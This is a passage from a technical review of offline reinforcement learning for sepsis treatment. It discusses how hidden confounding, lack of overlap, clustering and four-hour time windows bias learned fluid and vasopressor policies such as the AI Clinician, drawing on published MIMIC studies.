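The damage a hidden cause does over many decisions depends on how long the cause lasts. Suppose that severity is hidden for the same 500 severe and 500 mild patients, and that it lasts through two decisions. If doctors make each decision separately, with the same 80% chance of treating a severe patient and 20% chance of treating a mild one, they treat 320 severe patients and 20 mild ones both times. Severe patients then make up 94% of those treated twice, up from 80% of those treated after one decision. Of the patients who never get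 the drug, 94% are mild, so comparing "always treat" with "never treat" is even more misleading than comparing treatment with no treatment at a single decision.

Namkoong and colleagues show that the imbalance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In their example, the action has no effect, a hidden coin toss alone determines the outcome, and decision makers act more often when the coin has landed on the good side. Off-policy evaluation would rank always acting above never acting, even with unlimited data. A modest preference for treating severe patients compounds in the same way. If doctors treat 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones at each step, the ratio of severe to mild patients among those treated at every step is 1.5 after one decision and almost 1,500 after 18, the number of four-hour steps in the AI Clinician's 72 hours. This is close to a worst case, because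 the example has no recorded states. In a real stay, a difference in severity that lasted three days would probably show up in blood pressure, lactate or urine output, and an algorithm could adjust for part of it.

A *memoryless* confounder, by contrast, is drawn afresh at each step and, given the current recorded state, is independent of everything earlier. Kausik and colleagues give the example of an accident in the middle of treatment. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of momentary distress that the doctor notices but nobody records. Such confounders still bias the estimates. Kausik and colleagues studied this bias in *fitted Q-evaluation*, a form of off-policy evaluation that estimates value by repeated regression, working back one step at a time. If a memoryless confounder shifts the odds of treatment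 only slightly, the worst possible error grows with the square of the number of decisions, which is far slower than exponential growth.

Some causes could belong in either class, depending on what the state contains. Frailty lasts for the whole stay, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou argue that it could count as memoryless if the state included good enough substitutes for it, such as age, earlier illnesses and recent assessments of how well the patient functions. They doubt that medical records could provide good enough substitutes for socioeconomic status.

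Persistent hidden causes do more damage, but they are easier to detect. When a hidden condition lasts, a patient's earlier recorded states help predict later ones even after accounting for the current state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou proved that, under certain conditions, including that opposing influences do not cancel out, the hidden confounders are memoryless exactly when the recorded states and treatments have the Markov property.

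They then examined sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Adding the previous state improved predictions of the next one at 13 of 17 time points, and adding the state before that helped at 8 of 16. Going back further made no detectable difference. The current state alone was therefore not enough to predict the next one fully in this dataset. A lasting hidden cause would explain that, but so would slow-acting drugs or noisy measurements. The AI Clinician team's own check had supported the Markov assumption, but it was narrower and used different state summaries. Even if either test found no violation, a memoryless confounder could still be present.

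Some hidden causes might affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues think this is plausible for antibiotics in sepsis, where a doctor makes a first choice using unrecorded information and the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. It is less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, because doctors keep adjusting the doses and can look at the patient each time they do.

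### What doctors know that the record may lack

The most obvious candidate for an unobserved confounder in intensive care is the doctor's overall impression at the bedside, which strongly influenced fluid orders in the survey by Munroe and colleagues. Namkoong and colleagues list visual observations and conversations with patients among the information that doctors use but records seldom hold in coded form. Doctors form a new impression at each visit, but it reflects an underlying illness that persists between visits, so it is unlikely to be memoryless.

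Cold or mottled skin is a more specific sign. It suggests that too little blood is reaching the tissues, sometimes while blood pressure still looks acceptable. Under the 2026 guidelines, mottling can justify starting vasopressors early, so a doctor who follows them may be acting on a sign that many datasets leave out. If patients with mottled skin also die more often than their blood pressure and lactate would predict, early vasopressors will look worse than they are.

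Talks with the family about limiting treatment shift the estimates in the opposite direction. If the family and the doctors agree not to escalate care, the patient gets low doses and often dies, which makes low doses look dangerous. The AI Clinician team excluded patients who died soon after coming off vasopressors, but this rule would miss a patient whose family had refused the drugs from the start. Such an agreement usually holds for the rest of the stay, so it would affect a series of decisions.

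Doctors also treat sepsis by removing its source, such as by draining an abscess or taking out an infected catheter. After a surgeon drains an abscess completely, the patient is likely to need less vasopressor and to survive. An algorithm without data on the drainage could attribute the survival to the low dose. Billing codes may record the operation, but they don't reliably show whether it succeeded. If the surgeon tells the intensive care team that some infected tissue remains, the team may keep the doses high for a patient who is still in danger.

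Staffing is harder to classify. A nurse shortage that only delays a dose change does not confound the analysis. In a similar example from Hernán and Robins, tissue type affects who gets a heart transplant but does not predict death, so analysts can ignore it. A nurse shortage becomes a confounder if it also affects survival in other ways, for example because nobody notices a blocked breathing tube. The shortage may last for one shift, which is longer than a four-hour step but shorter than the whole stay.

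Namkoong and colleagues also name illnesses the patient already had as confounders. These can be missing from the data because people often arrive in the emergency department with no earlier record at that hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics, and it makes death more likely. Heart failure could plausibly confound the effect of fluids too, if a doctor suspects it and gives less fluid.

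The biases from hidden severity and hidden limits on care could partly cancel out in the average over all patients but still distort the algorithm's estimates for particular groups. The very old are one such group, because agreements to limit treatment are probably more common among them.

### Problems that resemble unobserved confounding

If an analyst leaves a recorded confounder out of the model, the bias is the same as from an unobserved one, but it is much easier to correct. Bruns-Smith and Zhou discuss a model for treating type 2 diabetes, built from insurance claims, whose state is a measure of long-term blood sugar. The state omits kidney function, although it affects the course of the disease and guidelines tell doctors to consider it. If the claims data contain kidney function, the analyst can add it and see how much the policy changes. If they don't, kidney function is an unobserved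 confounder, and no reanalysis of those data will remove the bias. A sign that appears only in free-text notes is an intermediate case, because someone could still extract it.

Lack of overlap means that doctors never, or almost never, gave some treatment to a certain kind of patient. Unlike hidden confounding, it sometimes shows up in the data as an empty cell, but a hidden cause can conceal it. Suppose doctors always give vasopressors to patients who look grey, and the record omits skin colour. At any given blood pressure and lactate level, the record contains both treated and untreated patients, so overlap seems adequate. If nurses began to record skin colour, that source of confounding would disappear, but no grey patient would have gone untreated, so the data would provide no direct evidence about withholding the drug from them. Bruns-Smith and Zhou face a similar trade-off when they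 add a patient's earlier states to the current one. The longer history can reduce bias, but fewer patients share the same history, so overlap gets worse.

Selection bias comes from how a study chooses its patients, and it can occur even if doctors assign treatment at random. The AI Clinician's exclusion rule was meant to reduce confounding, but it can introduce selection bias because it selects patients partly by whether they died. If a doctor stopped vasopressors because a patient seemed to be recovering, and the patient unexpectedly died that night, the rule would exclude that patient, and stopping vasopressors would look safer than it was. The rule probably removed more bias than it added, because few patients who seem to be recovering die within a day.

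*Partial observability* means that the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next. It becomes confounding only if the missing information also influences the treatment. Kausik and colleagues proved that partial observability can cause large errors even without confounding. In their example, the decision makers ignore the hidden condition, so sequential ignorability holds, but fitted Q-evaluation still fails. The policy's true value grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the estimate grows only logarithmically, even with unlimited data. The method fails because it treats the current state as a complete summary of the past, but the hidden condition depends on its own earlier values. Importance sampling over whole patient histories would avoid this particular error, but it needs far more data.

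Resistance to an antibiotic can start as partial observability and become unobserved confounding during a single hospital stay. At first, the doctor has no sign that the bacteria are resistant, and the database has no record of it. This is partial observability, because the resistance worsens the patient's chances without directly influencing the doctor's choices. Once the laboratory phones with an interim result, which MIMIC-IV does not keep, and the doctor changes the treatment in response, the resistance is an unobserved confounder.

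## Policies that withhold treatment from the sickest patients

Several groups trained policies on MIMIC records and found that the policies recommended little or no treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. An early sign of this appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues trained a neural network on 17,898 patients and compared its doses with the doctors' at three levels of severity. At SOFA scores up to 15, the doctors used vasopressors sparingly and the network recommended similarly sparing use. Above 15, the doctors used them often and the network's recommendations no longer resembled their choices. Raghu and colleagues thought the training data included too few such patients, and cautioned against relying on the network for them.

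In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied 19,275 patients from the same database. They found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores, which they said makes little clinical sense. They attributed this to nearly all of these patients getting aggressive treatment and many dying anyway. The records contain almost nobody that ill who went untreated, so they provide little evidence against a high estimated value for withholding treatment.

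Gottesman and colleagues also described the opposite error. A policy that could only decide when to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube) did so noticeably more often than doctors. The algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could give. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed account in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*. They trained a similar network on 7,956 patients, then changed one design choice at a time. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, two versions of the network were five to seven times as likely to recommend vasopressors as doctors were to give them. In high-risk patients, the networks rarely recommended the maximum dose of both drugs, which doctors commonly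 gave. Lu and colleagues suspected that the networks were not correctly adjusting for severity, or were extrapolating beyond anything doctors had tried.

When Lu and colleagues left earlier doses out of the state, the average recommended vasopressor dose rose 1.6 to 1.8 times, and the network recommended some vasopressor or fluid at every step. They explain this as confounding by past treatment. Patients who have already had a lot of a drug tend to get less of it now and to do worse, so an algorithm trained without the earlier doses attributes the worse outcomes to the smaller current dose. Changing only the random numbers used to start training also produced quite different vasopressor advice, although the policies had similar estimated values.

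### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, asked whether the AI Clinician had the same fault. They did not yet have its code, so they rebuilt the method from the published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, 40% of whom died, and they used one-hour time steps instead of four-hour ones. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, against roughly 15 to 20 for the doctors. But in a plot of its recommendations for one patient, the policy gave neither fluids nor vasopressors for much of hours 20 to 35, while the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the usual target of 65.

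Jeter and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is confounding by indication. The second is that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whose care differed from what the policy recommends, so a policy that differs from doctors' decisions in the hardest cases can avoid a bad score. That effect could not have changed the doses the AI Clinician learned, because the 2018 team used importance sampling only to score finished policies, but it could have influenced which of the 500 candidates they picked.

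The choice of patients may have worsened the problem. If every patient received both drugs at some point, many of the drug-free hours must come from before the shock set in or after recovery began. Patients are doing comparatively well during those hours, which would make withholding treatment look good.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody could judge the AI Clinician from one "cherry-picked trajectory", produced by a different model on a fraction of the data. They also found the patient peculiar, because the doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They attributed this to "external factors". That is a reasonable guess, but by making it they conceded that an unobserved confounder may have influenced the dose.

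They gave two pieces of evidence for the policy itself. First, it recommended more vasopressor on average than doctors had given, whereas a policy biased towards doing nothing would mostly recommend no drugs. Second, it overlapped with doctors' practice in 513 of 750 states, meaning that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in those states.

The reply is correct that Jeter and colleagues did not test the AI Clinician. They showed only that the same method, with other patients and shorter time steps, can yield a policy that scores well and leaves a patient in apparent shock untreated. The reply's averages don't rule out the same fault in the AI Clinician, because an average over all patients mostly reflects the less severely ill, who are more numerous. For example, the main network of Lu and colleagues gave some vasopressor at 60% of steps, compared with 16%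 for doctors, but still withheld high doses from the sickest patients. The figure of 513 states doesn't rule out the fault either, because the reply does not report how ill the patients in the other 237 states were.

Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician more directly in the 2022 safety study. The policy was less likely than doctors to leave patients with very low blood pressure without vasopressors and with little or no fluid. Across this and three other hazards, it made a dangerous choice at 20,079 of 984,269 decision points, compared with 21,489 for the doctors. This evidence favours the AI Clinician and is better than what either side had in 2019. But the doctors are an imperfect standard because, as Festor and colleagues accept, the data still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had deliberately left untreated. This inflated the doctors' count and distorted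 what the algorithm learned. Festor and colleagues also sorted the cases by blood pressure rather than SOFA score, so the policy's advice for patients with the most organ failure is still an open question.

### A model that may have copied the withdrawal of care

Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao audited two newer models in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. For real patients from MIMIC-III, they set lactate to each of 15 levels from low to very high, kept every other measurement the same, and recorded how the recommended doses changed. Guidelines recommend more support as lactate rises. But the Medical Decision Transformer's treatment intensity, a combined measure of fluids and vasopressors, fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and only partly recovered at the highest levels. HCT-RL raised its doses steadily, by about 10% in all.

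In a further test of vasopressor dosing alone, Ren and Liao lowered the blood pressure in patients' records, either by itself or together with a faster heart rate and rising lactate. The second case is more dangerous and should prompt a stronger response. The Medical Decision Transformer responded almost identically to both cases on MIMIC-III. On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, it recommended less vasopressor in the more dangerous case.

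Ren and Liao attribute this to the withdrawal of care. When doctors and families agree to stop trying to prolong life, doctors reduce vasopressors, often while lactate is very high. The Medical Decision Transformer learns by predicting the doses doctors gave, partly from earlier doses, so it could learn these reductions as if they were responses to lactate. The explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao could not check it because their data had no labels for the goals of care. Raising lactate while everything else stays the same also creates patients unlike any in the records, and the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary. Repeating the audit without patients who had comfort-care orders would be a fairly simple test. If the drop in doses disappeared, withdrawal of care would be the likely cause.

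Withdrawal of care, like other limits on treatment, makes low doses look dangerous, so it pushes an algorithm that learns from outcomes towards higher doses. It can help explain why a model that imitates doctors withholds drugs, but it does not explain the policies of Gottesman and colleagues, which were trained to maximise survival.

HCT-RL passed both tests, but its design makes that result hard to interpret. Its inputs exclude previous doses to keep it from copying them, but Lu and colleagues had found that leaving out previous doses makes a policy overtreat. HCT-RL's rising doses may therefore reflect a new bias toward overtreatment as well as the removal of the bias toward copying.

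### Four possible causes and how to tell them apart

**Too few untreated patients.** An algorithm that compares 25 dose combinations and picks the best will often pick one that doctors rarely used. Estimates for rare combinations vary widely because they are based on few patients, so one may come out highest by chance. A neural network can even assign a value to a treatment that nobody in that condition received, by extrapolating from healthier patients, most of whom do well without drugs. Both are problems with overlap, premise 3 of the argument for the AI Clinician.

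An analyst can check whether scarce data is the cause by counting the sickest patients who went untreated. If only a handful of patients with SOFA scores above 15 did, the records can't show what happens to such patients without treatment. In that case, the advice should also change when the analyst draws a new sample of patients, and disappear when the algorithm may choose only common treatments. The findings of Lu and colleagues fit this cause well, because their networks erred at both ends of the severity scale, each time towards something doctors seldom do. Hidden severity would make vasopressors look harmful in mildly ill patients too, so it can't explain why the networks recommended them so freely for those patients.

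If doctors tend to treat the sicker patients among those with the same recorded state, this hidden severity will make the drugs look harmful even where data are plentiful. A sign of this problem is that the policy advises against treatment even in states where doctors often chose either option, but the advice weakens as the analyst adds information about how ill the patients were.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) studied 21,189 intensive-care stays in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. When they clustered patients into states in the ordinary way, some states mixed patients in septic shock with patients who were not, and doctors had given the two groups very different vasopressor doses. Liu and colleagues argued that this mixing biases the algorithm towards the lower dose. When they regrouped the patients using canonical correlation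 analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, doses within a state became much more alike.

This repair helped because the record contained the severity information that the clustering had lost. Even afterwards, the policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them, which could reflect clusters that still mixed patients of differing severity, unrecorded severity, or a real benefit of lower doses. To test for unrecorded severity, researchers could ask doctors to rate how ill each patient looks before choosing a dose. If the rating predicted both the dose and survival among patients with the same recorded state, that would be evidence of unrecorded severity.

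The intubation policy shows that an algorithm with too few treatments to choose from can give odd advice. Adding the missing treatments and retraining would show whether this is the cause. Having too few options more naturally leads to overuse of the available treatments than to withholding, but it could still contribute to withholding if the dose levels are too coarse. The top vasopressor level covers everything from fairly high doses to extreme ones, so deaths among patients on the extreme doses make the whole level look worse. Splitting the level would show whether this matters.

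**Less treatment may be better.** Doctors may be overtreating, and a policy is useful only if it can disagree with them. Komorowski and colleagues point out that trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis found no difference in mortality, so a pressure somewhat below 65 mmHg does not prove that the advice was bad. For fluids, the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that recent trials favour neither a liberal nor a restrictive early strategy. But these trials compare more treatment with less, rather than with none. In ARISE FLUIDS, for example, the patients who got less fluid got vasopressors sooner. The trials therefore do not support withholding both fluids and vasopressors from patients with severe organ failure.

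Only a randomised comparison could show that less treatment is better for a given group of patients, and doctors would probably not accept one that left the sickest untreated. A trial of moderately lower doses is more realistic. If patients assigned to lower doses survived more often, that would count against the other three explanations, since random assignment removes the link between dose and severity.

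Varying doses within the usual range may also have only small effects. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on the records of 33,779 patients to predict how severity scores would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Adding the doctors' actual doses barely improved the predictions, and replacing those doses with randomly shuffled ones made little difference. The doses were not simply predictable from the patient's state, so doctors did vary them. Park and colleagues suggest that the variation was too small to have measurable effects, and that unobserved patient variables or chance may account for more of the differences in outcome. They also acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the doses properly, and the study predicted short-term severity rather than survival. Still, if ordinary variation in dose matters this little, a large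 estimated gain from withholding drugs is more likely to reflect bias or noise than a real benefit.

Lack of overlap seems the best-supported explanation for policies that give the very sickest patients minimal treatment, because doctors so rarely treat such patients that way. Hidden or lost severity better explains a milder bias against treatment in states where doctors are divided. Both problems can occur together. If a few very ill patients went untreated because their doctors could see that they were improving, the estimate for withholding treatment would be both imprecise and too optimistic.

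### Why staying close to the data is not enough

The usual remedy for thin data is to forbid treatments that doctors rarely chose, as the AI Clinician team did. In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019) looked up the 300 most similar patients and removed any treatment that doctors had chosen for fewer than 1% of them, so a treatment given to as few as three was still allowed. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* uses a language model trained to imitate doctors to propose a few treatments, then chooses among them using a separate value estimate. The stated reason is that maximising value alone "drifts toward treatments the records cannot verify".

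*Pessimistic learning* is a more gradual version of the same idea. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated value before comparing treatments:

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises}\quad \hat Q(s,a) - c\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of treatment $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the estimate is, and $c$ sets how cautious to be. Suppose that 400 very ill patients got a vasopressor and 45% survived, while only four did not get it, of whom three survived. An ordinary algorithm compares 45% with 75% and withholds the drug. An algorithm that first subtracts two standard errors from each rate compares about 40% with 32% and gives the drug.

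HCT-RL uses a method called conservative Q-learning, which doesn't calculate the uncertainty explicitly. It adds a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises during training:

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)\;-\;Q(s,a_{\text{doctor}})\right]$$

The term with the sum lowers the values of all treatments, especially those with very high values. The other term raises the value of the treatment the doctor actually chose. The two effects roughly cancel for treatments that doctors often gave, while treatments they never gave end up with low values. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the effect.

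Both remedies depend on how many patients received a treatment, and hidden severity does not reduce that number. In the 1,000-patient example, where doctors treated half of the patients, both options would pass any filter. A penalty of two standard errors would lower one survival rate by only about four points and the other by about three, while the misleading gap between them is almost 16 points. With more data, the penalty would shrink and the algorithm would choose the wrong treatment with more confidence. Penalizing small samples does not relax the assumption of no hidden confounding, which the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes to standard offline methods in general.

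Peng and colleagues may have found a real case. One of their policies copied the treatments doctors had given to similar patients who survived. It could recommend only what doctors had done, yet it recommended no treatment about twice as often as they did. Peng and colleagues suggested that the untreated survivors had been healthier to begin with.

High statistical confidence does not rule out confounding either. Liu and colleagues retrained their policy on 100 resampled versions of the data and, with 99% confidence, rejected 69.9% of the doctors' actions as worse than the policy's choice. They acknowledge that resampling cannot detect a bias in the data, because every new sample contains it.

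Staying close to the doctors limits how far a policy can go wrong, but a policy can treat as often as doctors do without matching their judgement about whom to treat. In the 1,000-patient example, a policy that treated a random half of the patients would match the doctors' overall rate but lead to 270 deaths instead of 258, because it would no longer direct the drug to the severely ill. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison. Their model of the clinicians' policy picks doses at random, in the proportions doctors used in each state, so it underestimates how well doctors do if they know more than the record holds.

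## Errors introduced by time windows and patient summaries

A fact can be in the hospital's record but missing from the algorithm's training data, because researchers train on a summary of the record. They extract some of its columns, cut each stay into time windows, reduce each window to a few numbers and often group these summaries into clusters. If doctors acted on information lost in these steps, its absence can bias the results just as an unrecorded cause would, although the information is still in the raw data.

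### Compression into clusters

The AI Clinician's states came from k-means, which groups patients whose measurements are close overall, regardless of which measurements doctors act on. Suppose researchers put 47 unrelated measurements on a common scale, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two randomly chosen patients, which is the measure k-means uses, would then average 94, with each measurement contributing 2. A gap of two standard deviations in lactate, which a doctor would be unlikely to ignore, contributes only 4. Patients with very different lactate levels can therefore land in the same cluster and get the same advice.

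Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the clustering affects the learned policy. They sorted the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies matched the first on 26% (± 5 percentage points) of treatment choices. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14% (± 2 percentage points).

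There were 25 treatments to choose from, so some of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring doses or between options with nearly the same estimated value. The test shows that the advice depends heavily on which differences between patients the clustering happens to keep, though it doesn't prove that any cluster hid a confounder. The AI Clinician team ran 500 clusterings and chose the policy with the best score, but that policy still depends on the clustering that produced it.

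In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code and compared its predictions with patients' notes. In one state, vital signs and laboratory results were mostly normal. The doctors' most common choice, made about a quarter of the time, was 30 millilitres of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, a combination that doctors had chosen 6 times out of 632. According to her notes, one patient in that state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery and had scans showing signs of fluid on her lungs, which explains the doctors' restraint.

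Another patient died, although the model had predicted survival in every simulated course. The patient's notes recorded lung cancer, but the state didn't include that diagnosis. The public code also omitted the Elixhauser index, a summary of a patient's other illnesses that was part of the published method. Ji and colleagues picked these cases because the model's behaviour looked suspicious, so they don't show how common the problem is.

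Many later policies replace the clusters with a neural network that compresses the patient's whole history. This keeps more information, but the network isn't trained specifically to keep what influenced the doctors' decisions. Lu and colleagues compared two common network designs and found that one led to much more frequent use of fluids than the other. They found no clinical or statistical reason to prefer either.

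### One four-hour window by the clock

Time windows can cause worse errors than clusters, because they can put events in the wrong order. Jeter and colleagues raised this objection to the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, using the example of a patient whose blood pressure plummets and recovers within a single window.

Suppose the patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 at 08:00 and 52 at 09:00. At 09:10, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The pressure is 74 at 10:00 and 79 at 11:00. The average for the window is 70, above the usual target of 65, and the recorded treatment is the highest dose, 0.15, so the patient appears in the data as someone with normal blood pressure who was given a vasopressor.

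Low pressure led to the treatment, which then raised the pressure. The state is supposed to describe the patient *before* the treatment, but it includes the raised pressure, so it records an effect of the drug in place of the low pressure that led to its use. If the doctor had done nothing and the pressure had stayed at 52, the average would have been 58.

The algorithm will then misestimate the drug's effect. If the pressure averages 78 in the afternoon, the drug appears to have raised it from 70, when the actual starting point was 52. The algorithm also compares this patient with untreated patients whose pressure stayed near 70 all morning and who were never in danger. If the treated patients die more often, the drug looks harmful. This is confounding by indication, even though the hospital recorded the fall in pressure.

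When Ji and colleagues simulated the bypass patient's course with the rebuilt AI Clinician, her blood pressure hardly changed after a vasopressor, although the drug's real effect is apparent within half an hour. This could be because the averages already included the drug's effect, or because the clusters were too broad.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed that averaging can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. They simulated a system in which treatment was more likely when recent measurements were low, then averaged the measurements over windows of different lengths. With the two longest windows, the estimated treatment effect had the wrong sign. When treatment did not depend on the measurements, the estimates were correct for every window length, so the error was a form of confounding. A model that used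 the exact times did not have this bias, though they had given all the models the correct values of everything except the treatment effect.

Time windows also group different treatments together. The AI Clinician's action combines the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose over four hours, so a litre of fluid given in 15 minutes counts the same as 250 millilitres an hour for four hours. *The role of discretization scales in causal inference with continuous-time treatment* (Sun and Crawford, 2023) describes this as having multiple versions of a treatment. If the versions have different effects, the treatment does not have a single well-defined value.

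### Pairing a summary with the next treatment

Researchers can restore the order by pairing each window's summary with the treatment given in the *next* window. The example patient's day then looks like this:

| Window | Average pressure | Highest vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 75 | 0 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 70 | 0.15 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 78 | 0.10 |

The usual method pairs the morning's pressure of 70 with the morning's dose of 0.15, while the corrected method pairs it with the afternoon's dose of 0.10. With this correction, every measurement in the state comes before the treatment it is paired with, so an effect of that treatment can't be mistaken for the reason for giving it.

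In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) describe the usual setup in sepsis research as taking the state and the treatment from the same four-hour window. Many published policies may therefore have learned from states that the treatment had already changed. Sun and Tang cite *Off by a beat*, a 2025 workshop paper by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, for the corrected pairing of state and treatment.

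The same table shows a weakness in the correction. The 0.15 dose is now paired with the earlier pressure of 75, and the next state has a pressure of 70. It looks as though the doctor gave a vasopressor to a patient with normal pressure and the pressure then fell. This happens because the correction counts the reading of 52, which prompted the treatment, as part of the treatment's outcome.

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) searched the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for high or low blood sugar readings followed within four hours by the appropriate change in insulin. They found 39,342 responses to high readings, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 to low readings, with a median delay of 8 minutes. When the records were divided into time windows, over 70%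 of these readings appeared to come after the insulin change they had prompted, even with the corrected pairing, and longer windows made the problem worse.

The share is high because doctors respond quickly. If a doctor reacts 14 minutes after a reading, both fall within the same clock hour about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many of the high and low readings and often merged several insulin changes into one.

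Lu and colleagues used a correction that avoids both errors. They ended the window at the moment of treatment and moved any later measurements into the next one. In the example, a one-hour window would end at 09:10, when the most recent pressure was 52, and the recovery to 74 would appear in the next window. They also kept the lowest and highest values from each hour so that averaging would not hide a brief fall. They considered the correction necessary but noted that it was rare in reinforcement learning.

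### A simulated trial of time windows

Frost and colleagues also tested how much using time windows worsens the learned policy in two simulated environments. One was LavaGap, a simple grid in which a program must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The other was the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. The policy set the insulin infusion of 30 virtual patients for up to 48 hours. Frost and colleagues modified the diabetes simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours.

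They first trained a program directly in each environment until it was competent but imperfect, and used it as the simulated clinician. Its decisions supplied the training data, which the researchers prepared in three ways:

- **Unprocessed data** kept the original times of the decisions.
- **Interpolated data** treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, even if the clinician had simply left the infusion running.
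- **Binned data** averaged the measurements and doses over windows of two or four hours, with each dose paired with the measurements from the window before.

The simulated clinician acted only on measurements that were in the data, so no unrecorded cause could confound the results. Any difference between the three versions had to come from the processing.

The researchers trained three algorithms 50 times on each version of the data. One imitated the clinician, and the other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, were designed to improve on the clinician while staying close to the data. In the diabetes simulator, both Q-learning algorithms clearly outperformed the clinician when trained on unprocessed data. They did worse with interpolated data, worse again with two-hour windows and worst with four-hour windows. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms performed worse than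 the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with unprocessed data. Results in the grid were very similar.

Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, an off-policy method, which did not detect the failure. On binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved in the simulator. The evaluation data contained the same false sequences of events that had distorted the learning. The method's predictions were reasonably accurate on unprocessed and interpolated data.

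Interpolating the data caused a different problem by splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions. The policy was therefore trained as if it could change the dose every ten minutes, but in the simulator a dose could run for much longer. The policies did worse than expected even when they could change the dose every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that the extra decisions gave small errors more chances to accumulate.

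The 60% loss may not carry over to sepsis. The simulated patients had few measurements, so averaging could remove a larger share of the useful information than it would in intensive care. The timing of decisions was also random, whereas doctors tend to return sooner when a patient is getting worse. The study also did not test algorithms that first estimate how patients move between states, as the AI Clinician does. The failure of the evaluation is harder to dismiss because most of the field relies on the same kind of evaluation. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had resampled their data into regular steps, and 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records.

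### The dispute over the four-hour step

The AI Clinician team conceded in 2019 that four-hour steps were coarse, but the convention survived. Sun and Tang list 13 sepsis papers, nine of which used four-hour steps alone. (The list gives ten, but it wrongly includes Jeter and colleagues, who used one-hour steps.)

Shorter steps put the state closer to the moment when the doctor decided, so the algorithm can adjust better for what the doctor was responding to. They also let the policy react faster. But the same stay then contains more decisions, which makes both learning and evaluation less stable. Lu and colleagues considered both one-hour and four-hour steps defensible, but their main network recommended vasopressors 40% more often with four-hour steps than with one-hour steps, and fluid alone 34% less often.

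Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020), in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation*, suggest as a rule of thumb using the widest window in which a change of treatment cannot yet affect the other measurements. If antibiotics take at least six hours to have a noticeable effect, six-hour windows could be acceptable. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes, so by this rule a four-hour window is far too long for them.

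Adams and colleagues tested time windows of one, three and six hours on the records of 9,523 emergency patients with sepsis. They compared antibiotics within the first hour with no antibiotics for the first 13 hours. A simple comparison found almost no difference in organ dysfunction three days after admission. After adjustment for the patients' changing condition, delay was harmful, and the estimates were much the same with all three windows. Wide windows are therefore not always misleading, but this finding may not apply to vasopressors. Starting antibiotics is a single change with a slow effect, while doctors adjust vasopressors repeatedly and see the effect almost at once.

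Sun and Tang made the most direct comparison of step lengths for fluids and vasopressors. They used the corrected pairing to train policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. For a fair comparison, they translated the doses so they could test each policy on data with any of the four step lengths. The estimated values below can be read as survival percentages; the doctors' value was 94.1. The effective sample size is the number of patients who in practice determine the estimate.

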